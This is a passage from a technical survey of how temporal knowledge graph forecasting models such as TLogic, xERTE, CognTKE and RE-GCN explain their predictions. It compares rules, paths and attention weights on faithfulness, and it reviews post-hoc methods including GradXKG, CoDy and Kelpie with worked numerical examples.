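One test query asked on whom the US Congress would impose sanctions on 30 November 2014. The first stage put China slightly ahead of Iran, with log probabilities of −2.69 and −2.71 (about 6.8 and 6.7 percent). The clues included China criticising Congress and Iran negotiating with it. The second stage correctly put Iran first. Li and colleagues point out that the negotiation with Iran took place on 19 November, while a visit by Congress to China was on 15 August.

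A user can inspect the clues, their dates and both sets of scores, but not the step that reversed the order. The second stage averages the vectors of all the entities in each day's graph before it combines the days, so a user can't measure how much the negotiation contributed. Li and colleagues' account is reasonable given the dates, but they don't report testing the model with the negotiation removed.

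CluSTeR's clues are usually single events rather than chains. In ICEWS18, one past event of the same type links the subject to the answer for 41.2 percent of training queries. Allowing any type of event raises this to 64.6 percent, and allowing two steps raises it to 86.2 percent. But the first stage alone had a validation MRR of 0.303 with one step and 0.276 with two. Longer searches reach more right answers but also many more wrong ones. Li and colleagues searched ICEWS18 for good two-step paths with an AMIE-type rule miner and found no strong connection between even the best paths and the events they were supposed to predict.

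### CognTKE's longer paths

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that models restricted to recent events lose older evidence. Their model, *CognTKE*, searches the subject's whole history in the first search step and only the last 15 time steps after that. With four search steps, a path for the Merkel query could start with a visit in February and continue with events from 25 July to 8 August.

The events in a CognTKE path need not be in date order. Chen and colleagues leave out the usual time constraint so that the model can use other connections between events. A path is therefore not necessarily a sequence in which each event led to the next.

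CognTKE removes a hidden influence on xERTE's weights, the trained entity vectors, by starting every entity, including Obama, with a vector of zeros. The model builds up a candidate's vector from the links that lead to it, using each link's relation and the time between the event and the query. A forecast therefore can't depend on a vector that summarizes Obama's training data, and the model can make forecasts about new entities.

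CognTKE's final score is harder to trace than xERTE's. Its attention weights determine how much each link adds to a candidate's vector, but a further trained layer then converts that vector of 64 numbers into a score, so a reader can't reproduce the ranking by adding up the weights.

The published diagrams also leave out links with attention weights below 0.4, and some of these may matter. For each link, the network first computes a value between 0 and 1 and then rescales the values of all the links that enter the same node. If two links have values of 0.9 and 0.1, their shares after rescaling are:

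- exp(0.9) / (exp(0.9) + exp(0.1)) ≈ 0.69
- exp(0.1) / (exp(0.9) + exp(0.1)) ≈ 0.31

The weaker link is below 0.4 on both measures, so it would not appear in the diagram, although it accounts for nearly a third of the input.

Chen and colleagues prove that the model can represent rules like TLogic's. For any set of rule-like paths, some parameter values give exactly those paths weights above a threshold. The theorem does not show that training finds these values.

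In one of their two case studies, the query concerns Ashraf Ghani, then president of Afghanistan, and the answer is NATO. Ghani had expressed an intent to meet or negotiate with NATO on 30 November 2014. The model reached NATO only through an additional "stay" link, which lengthens the path without adding evidence. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra link to the weak connection between Ghani's stated intent and the query relation.

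The longer paths help more on ICEWS05-15 than on ICEWS14. Using only the first step lowers MRR from 0.531 to 0.445 on ICEWS05-15. On ICEWS14, it lowers MRR only from 0.461 to 0.449, so direct past contacts are enough for most of the model's accuracy there.

### Rules with learned scores

Other models present rules as evidence but score them with vectors. *An Adaptive Logical Rule Embedding Model for Inductive Reasoning* (Mei, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALRE-IR, which collects all short paths from the last few days between the subject and each candidate. It removes the entities from each path, leaving a sequence of relations that a GRU converts into a vector. The rule's confidence is the cosine similarity between this vector and the vector of the query relation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when the two vectors point in similar directions.

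In one case from ICEWS14, the task was to name the party with which South Korea would sign a formal agreement:

| Candidate | What South Korea had done | Score |
|---|---|---|
| China | Expressed intent to cooperate, one day earlier | 0.496 |
| China | Expressed intent to cooperate economically, two days earlier | 0.285 |
| International government organizations | Expressed intent to provide economic aid, two days earlier | 0.347 |
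| Sierra Leone | Expressed intent to provide humanitarian aid, two days earlier | 0.214 |

ALRE-IR gives each candidate the score of its best rule, so China ranks first with 0.496, and its other rule doesn't affect the score. The reader therefore knows which rule decided the ranking. This method was also more accurate than averaging the vectors of all the paths. When Mei and colleagues averaged them instead, MRR on ICEWS14 fell from 0.540 to 0.420.

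The GRU can score a sequence of relations that never occurred in training, which TLogic cannot do. But its score of 0.496 is not the share of similar cases in which an agreement followed, so nobody can check it by counting.

The rule vectors also ignore dates. If Merkel had telephoned both Obama and Hollande in the last three days, the two would tie even if one call was more recent, unless another path gave one of them a higher score. In a sample of 100 wrong forecasts, Mei and colleagues found such ties, as well as forecasts of events that happened, but later than predicted.

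TECHS, introduced by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TECHS*, combines xERTE's approach with rules. It passes attention through a graph of entities and dates, although its chains run forward in time, and it adds up each entity's attention over all dates. Each link has two scores. One depends on the particular entities involved and the other only on the sequence of relations, as in a rule:

link score = attention of the previous node × (entity score + λ × relation score)

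With an attention of 0.6, an entity score of 0.7, a relation score of 0.4 and λ = 0.5, the link's score is 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.54. The model then normalises the link scores. As printed, the normalisation formula makes the weights of all links into a node add up to 1, which would give every node the same attention. Judging by their text, Lin and colleagues seem to normalise over all the links in a round, which would avoid the problem.

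A separate algorithm extracts rules by following the chains, removing the names and multiplying the relation scores. These rules are readable but leave out the entity score, which accounts for 0.42 of the 0.54 in the example. The printed algorithm also multiplies a link's score by the combined score of the node before it, rather than by the score of the individual chain. Two chains that meet at a node and continue along the same link therefore get the same weight, even if one was much weaker up to that point.

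*TECHS* combines the two kinds of score at every link. *Towards Unified Neurosymbolic Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs* (2025), by the same developers, says that mixing them this way limits interpretability. Their new model keeps the two apart at each step and combines only the results.

*INFER* criticises rule-based models for treating a past fact as either 1 or 0, which ignores how often the fact has occurred and whether it is still valid. A graded value could distinguish one meeting in January from weekly contact throughout the summer. Readers can check a value based on counts and dates, as in CountTRuCoLa, by recalculating it, but a value computed from embeddings would add a hidden step to an otherwise readable rule.

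### Paths, subgraphs and rules compared

These models and the rule learners produce three kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Example model | What the reader sees | What the reader can recalculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | TimeTraveler | One chain of events that leads to the answer | Nothing, but each event can be looked up |
| Weighted subgraph | xERTE | Events for several candidates, with their weights | The candidates' totals, but not the weights |
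| Rule with groundings | TLogic | A general pattern, its confidence and the events that fit it | The confidence and the score |

The differences matter when some of the evidence turns out to be wrong. Suppose an analyst learns that Merkel's phone call to Obama on 22 July never took place.

If the explanation is a path consisting only of that call, the analyst knows only that this path is invalid. The model followed up to 100 paths, and another may also lead to Obama.

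The analyst can use the weighted subgraph from the worked example to estimate by hand how removing the call would affect the forecast. All of Merkel's first-round attention would then go to Hollande. If the other weights stayed the same, he would finish with 0.50 and Obama with 0.40, so the forecast would change. But xERTE would compute new vectors for the smaller graph, which could change the other weights, so the analyst has to rerun the model to be sure.

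With the TLogic rules from the earlier calculation, an analyst can work out the new score without rerunning the model. If the telephone rule has no other grounding for Obama, his score falls from 0.526 to 0.250, the score from the three-event rule, and the analyst can compare this with the other candidates' scores. ALRE-IR's rules look similar, but without the network an analyst could only remove a rule whose path had become invalid and use the candidate's next-best score. The analyst could not score any path that the model hadn't already listed.

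## Do rules, paths and attention weights show what decided the forecast?

A faithful explanation lets a user predict how a forecast would change if the evidence changed. For the disputed telephone call, a user could work out TLogic's new score for Obama by hand but had to rerun xERTE to get its score. Such checks matter because forecasts rarely come with a known correct explanation, which is also why, according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), faithfulness is much harder to establish than plausibility. Rule-based models are an exception, since their scoring formula fully explains how each score was produced.

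### What an exact score leaves open

In TLogic and in CountTRuCoLa, the model by Gastinger and colleagues, a full list of the rules that contributed to a score, with their values, is faithful by construction. But users will often read only the top of that list. CountTRuCoLa has 53,553 rules for ICEWS14 and combines up to ten of them for each candidate. In the Alexis T. forecast, the strongest rule scored 0.17 and the combined score was about 0.22. The other rules together had the same effect as a single rule scoring 0.06 (1 − 0.83 × 0.94 ≈ 0.22). Naming only the strongest rule therefore gives a fair account of that score, but it would not if ten rules had similar scores.

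Overlap also makes it hard to measure how much one rule mattered. Suppose two rules each give a candidate a score of 0.9. Noisy-or combines them into 0.99, and deleting either rule lowers the total only to 0.90. Each rule looks almost unnecessary, although the candidate would have no score if both were deleted. Whole types of rule can also substitute for each other. On ICEWS14, CountTRuCoLa reaches an MRR of 0.428 with xy-rules alone, but removing all of them from the full model only lowers its MRR from 0.450 to 0.390.

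The strongest rule may not affect the ranking. Suppose Merkel telephoned both Obama and Hollande four days ago, and the telephone rule gives each of them 0.30. A weaker rule applies only to Obama and gives him 0.05, so his combined score is 1 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.335 and he ranks first. The telephone rule supplies most of his score, but the weaker rule puts him ahead of Hollande. A user can see this only by comparing the rules for both candidates, which CountTRuCoLa's explanation tool displays.

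Tracing a rule's confidence to past cases also doesn't show what caused the pattern, which may reflect only habit or repeated news coverage. An analyst who wants to know why an event will happen, rather than why the model ranked it first, has to look outside the model.

A faithful explanation of one model does not automatically apply to another. The correct answer to the Alexis T. query ranked first in CountTRuCoLa but eighth in RE-GCN. The event that triggered CountTRuCoLa's strongest rule was four days old, and RE-GCN's window covers only three days. Gastinger and colleagues suggest that the short window may be the reason for the lower rank. Retraining RE-GCN with a longer window would test this hypothesis.

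### Overlapping rules and inflated scores

A traceable score can still mislead a user who reads it as a probability. Gastinger and colleagues compared the average score of CountTRuCoLa's top candidate on ICEWS14 with how often that candidate was correct:

| Rules combined for each candidate | Average score of top candidate | Top candidate correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule alone | 27.1% | 32.9% |
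| Ten best, noisy-or | 51.3% | 35.6% |
| 100 best, noisy-or | 56.6% | 34.0% |
| Ten best, each weighted 0.8 times the one before | 42.2% | 35.9% |

Noisy-or inflates the scores because it treats each rule as independent evidence. Suppose two rules fire in the same 100 past cases, and the predicted consultation followed in 40 of them. Each rule has a confidence of 0.40, and the chance of a consultation when both fire is also 0.40, because the second rule adds no information. Noisy-or gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. With ten such rules it gives 0.994, and CountTRuCoLa's decreasing weights lower this only to 0.87.

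Real rules rarely overlap so completely, but an explanation can still list several reasons that look independent even though they are all signs of one close relationship.

Using only the best rule makes the scores too low because it ignores separate evidence from other rules. CountTRuCoLa's smoothing may also lower them. On ICEWS14, the model adds 30 to the denominator when it estimates a rule's confidence at each time distance, so 20 successes in 50 cases give 20/80 = 0.25 instead of 0.40.

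Errors can cancel out in an average, so Gastinger and colleagues also sorted all candidates into ten bands by score. With 100 rules, the scores in every band were higher than the share of candidates that were correct. With the best rule alone, scores between 0.5 and 0.8 were too low. With ten weighted rules, the scores were still slightly too high, but candidates in higher bands were consistently correct more often. A higher score from this version therefore indicates stronger support, though a score of 0.42 does not mean a 42 percent chance of being correct.

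### What a path leaves out

A path is faithful in a narrower sense than a rule-based score because it shows only which links TimeTraveler's agent followed, not which links the agent rejected or why it chose as it did.

In the Nigerian forecast, the link to Muhammadu Buhari seemed to matter more than the appeal he had made. A user could test this by changing the appeal to a threat and rerunning the model. If the forecast stayed the same, the path would have identified the right entity, but an analyst who cited the appeal as the reason would be wrong.

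CluSTeR's paths show how the model found a candidate but not how its second network ranked it.

### The dispute over attention weights

Much of the debate about attention concerns models that classify text. Such a model turns each word into a vector, weights each vector and bases its output on the weighted sum. If the weights explain the output, the heavily weighted words should affect it most, and very different weights should lead to a different output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both conditions in *Attention is not Explanation*.

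In one of their examples, the model put a large attention weight on the word "waste" in a negative film review and gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning that it was almost certainly negative. When Jain and Wallace moved the attention to other words, mainly "was", and kept the rest of the model fixed, the score was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by only 0.006. A display that highlighted "waste" would have convinced most readers, even though the model gave the same score with the emphasis on "was".

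They also deleted words one at a time and compared the effect of each deletion with the word's attention weight. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no relation, was about 0.3 for film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 for posts about hockey and baseball.

Jain and Wallace suspect the cause is the network that produces the word vectors. It reads the text in both directions and mixes information from the surrounding words into each vector, so a weight on "waste" may be a weight on much of the sentence. When they used a simpler network that keeps the words separate, the correlation was about 0.375 higher on average. The weights also behaved as expected when the model detected diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words are strong evidence.

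In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) reached the more moderate conclusion that attention is a noisy guide to importance. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they found that setting the largest weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged, although the words with the largest weights generally had more influence than those with the smallest.

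In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object to the experiment with replaced weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with a component learned together with its other parts. Jain and Wallace detached that component and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that a trained model could produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

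They propose tests that keep the model intact. The first trains it with equal attention weights for all words. On a news dataset, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention made little difference there, so that dataset can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes data, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Another test puts a trained model's attention weights into a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the original model's weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter.

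Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original outputs with different attention weights. They succeeded on several datasets, although the weights usually could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's experiment. The simple network scored only 0.700 on film reviews when given these weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter agree with Jain and Wallace on more than their papers' titles suggest. They find the weak correlations convincing and confirm that some models can produce similar outputs with different weights. They think attention can be a plausible explanation without being the one faithful account. But an analyst deciding which event to double-check needs weights that match how much the forecast changes when each event is deleted, and Wiegreffe and Pinter don't dispute Jain and Wallace's evidence on that point.

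### Tests on graph attention

*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have misread graph attention. Each layer of a graph attention network gives every link a weight. The usual method averages a link's weights over the layers, which ignores that information from an early layer also has to pass through the later ones.

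In their example, a link into the node being classified has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The information it carries in the first layer then passes through the node's link to itself, which has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer. The link therefore contributes 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475 in total, while the average of its two weights is 0.575. Averaging can cause a much larger error for distant links. A first-layer link with a weight of 0.9 contributes only 0.009 if the next link has a weight of 0.01.

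To compare the two methods, Shin and colleagues weakened one link at a time and measured how far the model's confidence fell. They did this for 100 nodes in each of seven graphs, using GAT, the best-known graph attention network, and GATv2, a later version. The table gives the correlations for two-layer networks on Cora, a graph of scientific papers linked by citations.

| Network | Averaged weights | Weights multiplied along each route |
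|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| GATv2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the weights gave correlations of 0.69 to 0.88 across the seven graphs for GAT, but at most 0.27 for GATv2. Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable" with the right calculation, but the GATv2 correlations don't support such a general claim. The multiplied weights did identify the links whose weakening changed GATv2's predicted category, scoring 0.96 on Cora, where chance would score 0.5.

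The method used to weaken the links may have affected these results. It set a link's raw score to zero before the model converted scores into weights. Since exp(0) = 1, this doesn't remove the link, and it would strengthen a link whose raw score was negative.

Artificial graphs allow a more direct check because the correct explanation is known. In one, a node's category depends on the path from an infected node. Multiplying the attention weights of a three-layer GATv2 network distinguished links on this path from other links with a score of 0.86. Averaging the weights scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. However, these graphs have no dates, and the networks classify nodes instead of ranking possible answers to a query.

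### Applying the tests to xERTE

In a text classifier, a further layer turns the weighted sum into an output, so very different weights can lead to the same result. In xERTE, the attention that reaches each candidate is its score, so moving attention from Oman to another country would directly lower Oman's score in the Ashton forecast. Han and colleagues also calculate the contribution scores they display by multiplying the weights along each chain, as Shin and colleagues recommend.

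Even so, the event with the largest contribution may not decide the forecast. In the worked example for the Merkel query, the consultation with Hollande carried 0.6 of the attention and the telephone call to Obama carried 0.4. If the other second-round weights stay the same, deleting each event has this effect:

| Event deleted | Obama | Hollande | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.30 | Obama |
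| Consultation with Hollande (0.6) | 0.70 | 0 | Obama |
| Telephone call to Obama (0.4) | 0.40 | 0.50 | Hollande |

The forecast depends on the telephone call, the event with the smaller attention weight. Removing the event with the larger weight only increases Obama's lead, because all of the attention weight for Merkel then goes to the call.

Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixed word vectors could apply to xERTE too, since it computes its attention weights from vectors that also reflect other events and the training data.

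An example from Han and colleagues shows how easily a plausible explanation can be mistaken for a faithful one. The task was to predict whom students would criticise on 17 November 2014. Han and colleagues compared two versions of xERTE, one with dates encoded in its vectors and one without, by the attention each gave to four earlier events between students and the military.

| Event in 2014 | With dates | Without dates |
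|---|---|---|
| Conventional military force, 17 January | 0.0123 | 0.0152 |
| Conventional military force, 22 May | 0.0186 | 0.0122 |
| Conventional military force, 18 August | 0.0235 | 0.0159 |
| Unconventional violence, 25 August | 0.0348 | 0.0021 |

Han and colleagues call the first version more interpretable because it gives recent events more attention, while the weights in the second vary without a clear pattern. But each version ranks candidates with its own weights, so the second column may be an equally faithful record of a model that handles time badly. The last event is also of a different type, so its weight may not depend only on its date.

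Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests would suit xERTE well. The sampling already favours recent events, so giving every sampled link equal weight would show how much the learned weights add. Han and colleagues vary the sampling method, the time encoding and the way the model adds up attention, but they don't make this comparison. Training several copies with different random seeds would show whether the same event stays at the top of the Ashton explanation.

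### What xERTE's survey measured

The chance level of about 39 percent in Han and colleagues' survey of 53 people follows from how they marked its 21 questions, three for each of seven events. Each event came with two pieces of evidence with high contribution scores and two with low scores, so a respondent who guessed had these chances:

- **Most relevant piece:** either of the two high-scoring pieces counted as correct, so the chance was 2/4 = 1/2.
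- **Least relevant piece:** either of the two low-scoring pieces counted as correct, so the chance was again 1/2.
- **Ranking all four:** both high-scoring pieces had to come before both low-scoring ones. This is true of 4 of the 24 possible orders, a chance of 1/6.

The average is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/6) / 3 = 7/18, or about 39 percent. Respondents averaged 70.5 percent, and the majority answer was correct for 18 of the 21 questions.

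The questions make some of this agreement easy to achieve. In one question, the event was the UN Security Council accusing South Sudan on 17 December 2014. The high-scoring evidence included the Council threatening South Sudan with sanctions a day earlier. The low-scoring evidence, South Africa cooperating with South Sudan and John Kerry visiting the country, did not mention the Council.

In five of the seven rounds, the two high-scoring pieces of evidence name both parties to the event, while the low-scoring ones name only one. A respondent who ranked the evidence by how many parties it named, and guessed when there was a tie, would answer 19 of the 21 questions correctly on average. The worked example in Han and colleagues' instructions follows the same pattern. The survey therefore can't show whether respondents recognised good reasons for an event or just matched the names.

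Respondents also saw the event that had happened, not xERTE's forecast. Their answers measure plausibility, and they would have been the same if another model had selected the same evidence by a different process.

Faithfulness is easier to establish for CountTRuCoLa, but plausibility is untested because Gastinger and colleagues report no user study. Such a study could usefully test whether people who see ten overlapping rules take them for ten independent reasons.

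## Can an embedding model be explained after it has been trained?

RE-GCN produces a ranking without any rules, paths or attention weights, so a user who wants reasons for its forecasts needs a post-hoc method. Researchers have developed four main approaches, mostly for simpler kinds of graph:

- GradXKG uses gradients to measure how sensitive a score is to each entity in the input. Its developers built it for temporal knowledge graphs.
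- CoDy searches for past events whose removal changes the forecast. It works on temporal graphs without relation types, such as records of who messaged whom.
- Kelpie removes training facts and retrains part of the model. It works on static knowledge graphs, which have no dates.
- KGEPrisma, eXpath and LinkLogic use readable rules or paths as a substitute for the model's own calculation. They also work on static knowledge graphs.

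### Necessary and sufficient events

Most tests of these methods delete events from the input and rerun the model. A set of events is necessary if the forecast changes without it, and sufficient if the forecast stays the same when the model receives only that set. Papers usually call scores from these tests "fidelity", but the exact definition varies. Sparsity is the share of candidate events that an explanation includes, so a lower figure means a shorter explanation.

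Suppose Merkel's recent history contains three events involving Obama: she telephoned him, expressed an intent to meet him, and praised him. A made-up model gives Obama a base score of 0.30. It adds 0.50 if the history contains the call, the expression of intent or both, and another 0.05 if it contains the praise. It gives Hollande a score of 0.60.

| Events deleted | Obama's score | First place |
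|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | Obama |
| Praise | 0.80 | Obama |
| Call | 0.85 | Obama |
| Expression of intent | 0.85 | Obama |
| Call and expression of intent | 0.35 | Hollande |

The call and the expression of intent decide the forecast, but deleting one event at a time makes them look irrelevant and the praise look most important. This happens because either of the two is sufficient without the other. The call alone, for example, would give Obama 0.80. They are necessary only as a pair, which has a sparsity of 2/3. A search for necessary events and a search for sufficient events can therefore return different explanations of the same forecast, and both can be correct.

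### Tracing a score with gradients

A gradient is the rate at which a model's score changes when one of the numbers inside the model changes slightly. *GradXKG* (Yuan and Eldardiry, 2023) uses gradients to find the entities that contributed most to a forecast. The method applies to models in which a relational graph convolutional network (RGCN) computes entity vectors for each day and a second network combines the vectors from different days into a score. The RGCN passes messages using a separate matrix for each relation.

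For the RGCN, they adapt Grad-CAM, a method for finding the regions of an image that led to a classification:

importance of entity n = ReLU( Σ αₖ × Hₖₙ )

Here Hₖₙ is the number in position k of the entity's vector, and αₖ is the gradient for that position, averaged over all entities. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. The method repeats this calculation for each relation and each layer, then averages the results.

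If the average gradients for two positions are 0.5 and −0.2, an entity with the vector (0.8, 0.6) has an importance of 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28. For an entity with the vector (0.2, 0.9), the total is −0.08. The method sets this to zero, so it doesn't show which entities lowered the score.

For the second network, Yuan and Eldardiry use integrated gradients, which compare a day's actual output H with a baseline H′, such as all zeros:

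contribution = (H − H′) × average gradient between H′ and H

Averaging gradients helps when evidence is redundant. Suppose the evidence from each of two days has a strength of 1, and the model adds the two strengths but caps the score at 1. At the actual input, a small change to either strength doesn't affect the score, so both ordinary gradients are zero. As both strengths rise together from 0 to 1, each gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5 and each day gets half the credit.

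GradXKG multiplies the results of the two stages to give each entity an importance score on each day. For a query about whom John Kerry would negotiate with on 24 July 2014, it highlighted Barack Obama, the UN Security Council and politicians from the Middle East. The correct answer was Benjamin Netanyahu. A user can see which entities mattered but not which events, because the method averages over the relations.

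Yuan and Eldardiry tested GradXKG on two forecasting models, RE-NET and CEM. They measured fidelity as the average fall in the score after removing important entities. Stability is the share of the selected entities that the method selects again after a slight change to the graph. These are the ICEWS14 results for explanations of five entities, with times relative to GradXKG on CEM:

| Explanation method | Model explained | Fidelity | Stability | Time |
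|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradXKG | CEM | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| Deletion of entities | CEM | 0.81 | 0.95 | 97.8 |
| Integrated gradients only | CEM | 0.57 | 0.53 | 1.3 |
| GradXKG | RE-NET | 0.61 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| Deletion of entities | RE-NET | 0.77 | 0.85 | 76.6 |
| Built-in rules | TLogic | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Built-in path | TimeTraveler | 0.59 | 0.69 | 1.6 |

GradXKG captures much of what deletion finds and takes about a hundredth of the time. But the last two rows don't support Yuan and Eldardiry's suggestion that it is more faithful than TLogic's rules, because each row measures the fall in a different model's score, and the models score candidates on different scales. Overlapping rules also keep TLogic's score from falling much after a deletion, even though the full list of rules explains that score exactly. The printed fidelity formula removes only one entity from each graph, so redundant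 evidence gets a low fidelity value.

Two annotators also rated 50 explanations from each method. GradXKG's heat maps scored highest for giving enough context to understand the forecast. The annotators relied on their own knowledge, so their ratings measure plausibility.

RE-GCN was not among the models tested, and it doesn't fit the method's assumptions well. It uses one message-passing matrix for all relations and carries each day's vectors into the next day. An entity's importance on 8 August could therefore partly come from events on 7 August.

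### Searching for events that change the forecast

In *Greedy and CoDy*, Qu, Gomm and Färber (2024) look for counterfactual explanations by deleting past events. They explain models that predict whether a given interaction will happen, such as a user editing a Wikipedia page. A score of zero or more means yes, and a deletion succeeds if it changes the answer.

There are too many possible deletions to test them all. The paper limits the search to 64 candidate events near the predicted interaction, but these still form 2,016 pairs, 41,664 sets of three and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sets in all. It presents two ways to search these sets.

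GreeDy tries deleting each of up to ten events, keeps the deletion that moves the score furthest towards the opposite answer, and repeats. It stops when the answer changes or when no further deletion helps. In the Merkel example, it would delete the praise first and lower Obama's score to 0.80. Deleting either of the other events would then change nothing, so GreeDy would stop without finding the pair that matters.

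CoDy uses Monte Carlo tree search, with each node in the tree representing a set of deleted events. In each round, it picks an untested set by balancing how far similar deletions have moved the score with how little it has explored that part of the tree. It then runs the model without those events and updates the tree. Once it finds a set that changes the answer, it ignores larger ones. If no set changes the answer within 300 rounds, it returns the one that moved the score furthest.

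Qu and colleagues tested GreeDy and CoDy on TGN, a widely used model for temporal graphs, using three datasets. They compared them with T-GNNExplainer, which looks for events sufficient to preserve a prediction. The table shows the share of predictions that changed after deleting the explanation. GreeDy and CoDy tried the closest events first and, among equally close ones, the most recent.

| Dataset | Original prediction | T-GNNExplainer | GreeDy | CoDy |
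|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-Messages | Correct | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| UCI-Messages | Wrong | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| UCI-Forums | Correct | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| UCI-Forums | Wrong | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Wikipedia | Correct | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Wikipedia | Wrong | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

CoDy's explanations were also short, with a sparsity of 0.04 to 0.08, compared with 0.29 to 0.43 for T-GNNExplainer. But CoDy found no counterfactual for 82 percent of the correct Wikipedia predictions. Qu and colleagues suggest that most past events support a correct prediction, so removing a few of them isn't enough to change it. The search may also have stopped too early. In a longer experiment on these predictions, some versions of CoDy needed 1,000 rounds or more to overtake GreeDy.

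The sufficiency results need more caution. The printed formula counts the predictions that change when the model is given only the explanation, but the text and the reported scores treat a high value as good. If the scores are instead the share of predictions that stayed the same, even a version of GreeDy that picked events at random preserved 93% to 99% of the wrong predictions. One possible reason is that many of the wrong predictions were real interactions that TGN had rated unlikely, and it would probably still rate them unlikely with almost no history, whichever events remained.

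Deletion tests can produce a history unlike anything in the training data, such as one in which Merkel, who appears in the news constantly, has taken part in only one event. If the forecast changes, the reason may be the strange history and not the loss of the deleted events. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen events would give a basis for comparison.

### Applying deletion search to RE-GCN

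A deletion search on RE-GCN would need a different definition of success, because RE-GCN ranks thousands of candidates. Success could mean any change in which candidate ranks first, or a fall in one candidate's rank.

The search would also have many more events to consider. ICEWS14 contains about 250 events a day, so a three-day window holds about 750 events, which form about 280,000 pairs. CoDy can leave out distant events, but a search on RE-GCN limited to Merkel's own events would miss how other leaders' consultations affect the forecast about her.

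Yu and Ha set a harder task in *From Explanations to Interventions* (September 2026), where edits to past events must make the model rank a particular alternative first. They allow up to two edits, each of which can delete or insert an event, or change its date, its relation or one of the entities involved.

The method works with models whose reasoning a program can follow, including TLogic. For the Merkel query, it might find a TLogic rule that would lead to Hollande if one more event had occurred. It would then propose inserting that event, or changing an existing event to fit the rule, and rerun TLogic on the edited history to check whether Hollande ranks first.

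Yu and Ha used 100 queries from each of ICEWS14 and ICEWS18 and targeted the candidates ranked second, fifth and tenth. With up to 32 proposed single edits per case, the method moved the target to first place in 74.7 percent of cases on ICEWS14 and 91.3 percent on ICEWS18. When the proposals came from a generator without access to TLogic's rules, the success rate fell to 14.7 and 8.0 percent. A search on RE-GCN would also lack readable rules, though RE-GCN might be easier or harder to influence than TLogic.

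They also tried weakening the evidence for TLogic's top-ranked candidate without trying to promote a particular replacement. When this changed the forecast, the second-ranked candidate took first place 91.8 percent of the time, and the fifth and tenth never did. Counterfactuals like CoDy's therefore reveal little about what would move a candidate from further down the ranking into first place.

In one example, TLogic forecast whom Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the president of Egypt, would consult on 28 September 2018. It ranked the South Korean president, Moon Jae-in, first and the correct answer, Netanyahu, ninth. On 24 September, Netanyahu had expressed an intent to meet Sisi. Moving this event to 27 September raised Netanyahu's score from 0.286 to 0.738 and put him first, while moving it to the 25th or 26th left him ninth. This shows how much TLogic's forecast depended on the date, but not that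 a later statement would have made a real meeting more likely.

Many successful edits create unusual histories. Yu and Ha's method succeeded in 1,039 of 1,800 cases across these two datasets and four others without relation types. Only 338 of these successes remained when they required every new combination of entities, including the relation if there was one, to have occurred before.

### Removing training facts

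RE-GCN's trained vectors account for much of its accuracy, but deleting events from its input leaves them unchanged. Kelpie instead examines the influence of training facts. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) describes how Kelpie works.

Kelpie first selects the 10, 20 or 30 most promising facts. It removes one or more of them and retrains the vectors of the entities and relations in facts connected to the subject, keeping the rest of the model fixed. It then measures how much the answer's rank changes. An explanation can contain up to four facts, so 20 candidates give 6,195 possible explanations.

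Kelpie uses "sufficient" in a different sense from CoDy. To test for sufficiency, it adds facts to other entities and checks whether the model now predicts the same answer for them. If the facts about Merkel were sufficient in this sense, adding them to another leader would make the model predict that this leader consults Obama.

Partial retraining can miss indirect influence. A fact about a third country might affect the forecast by changing vectors that Kelpie keeps fixed. Full retraining would include this effect, but it takes much longer and adds random variation.

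Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *From Latent to Lucid*, show how much a model's forecasts can change when only the random seed changes. They selected facts that a model ranked first, which gives an MRR of 1, and retrained the model on the same data with a different seed. On Kinship, a graph of family relationships, the MRR of a DistMult model fell to 0.64. A change in one forecast after retraining is therefore weak evidence unless it recurs over several runs.

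### Readable substitutes for the model

KGEPrisma, the method that Wehner and colleagues introduce, avoids retraining by looking for patterns shared by facts with similar vectors:

1. It finds the 40 training facts whose vectors are closest to those of the predicted fact.
2. It keeps the pairs of entities that have the predicted relation and creates false pairs by swapping in random entities.
3. It lists the short paths around each pair and replaces the entities with general types such as "person".
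4. It trains a simple model to distinguish true pairs from false ones and identifies the paths that help most.
5. It fills in the names again to produce a rule, a set of facts or an analogy with a similar case.

A prediction that Alice knows Bob might be explained by the rule that people know the colleagues of their acquaintances, together with the facts that Alice knows Tom and Tom works with Bob.

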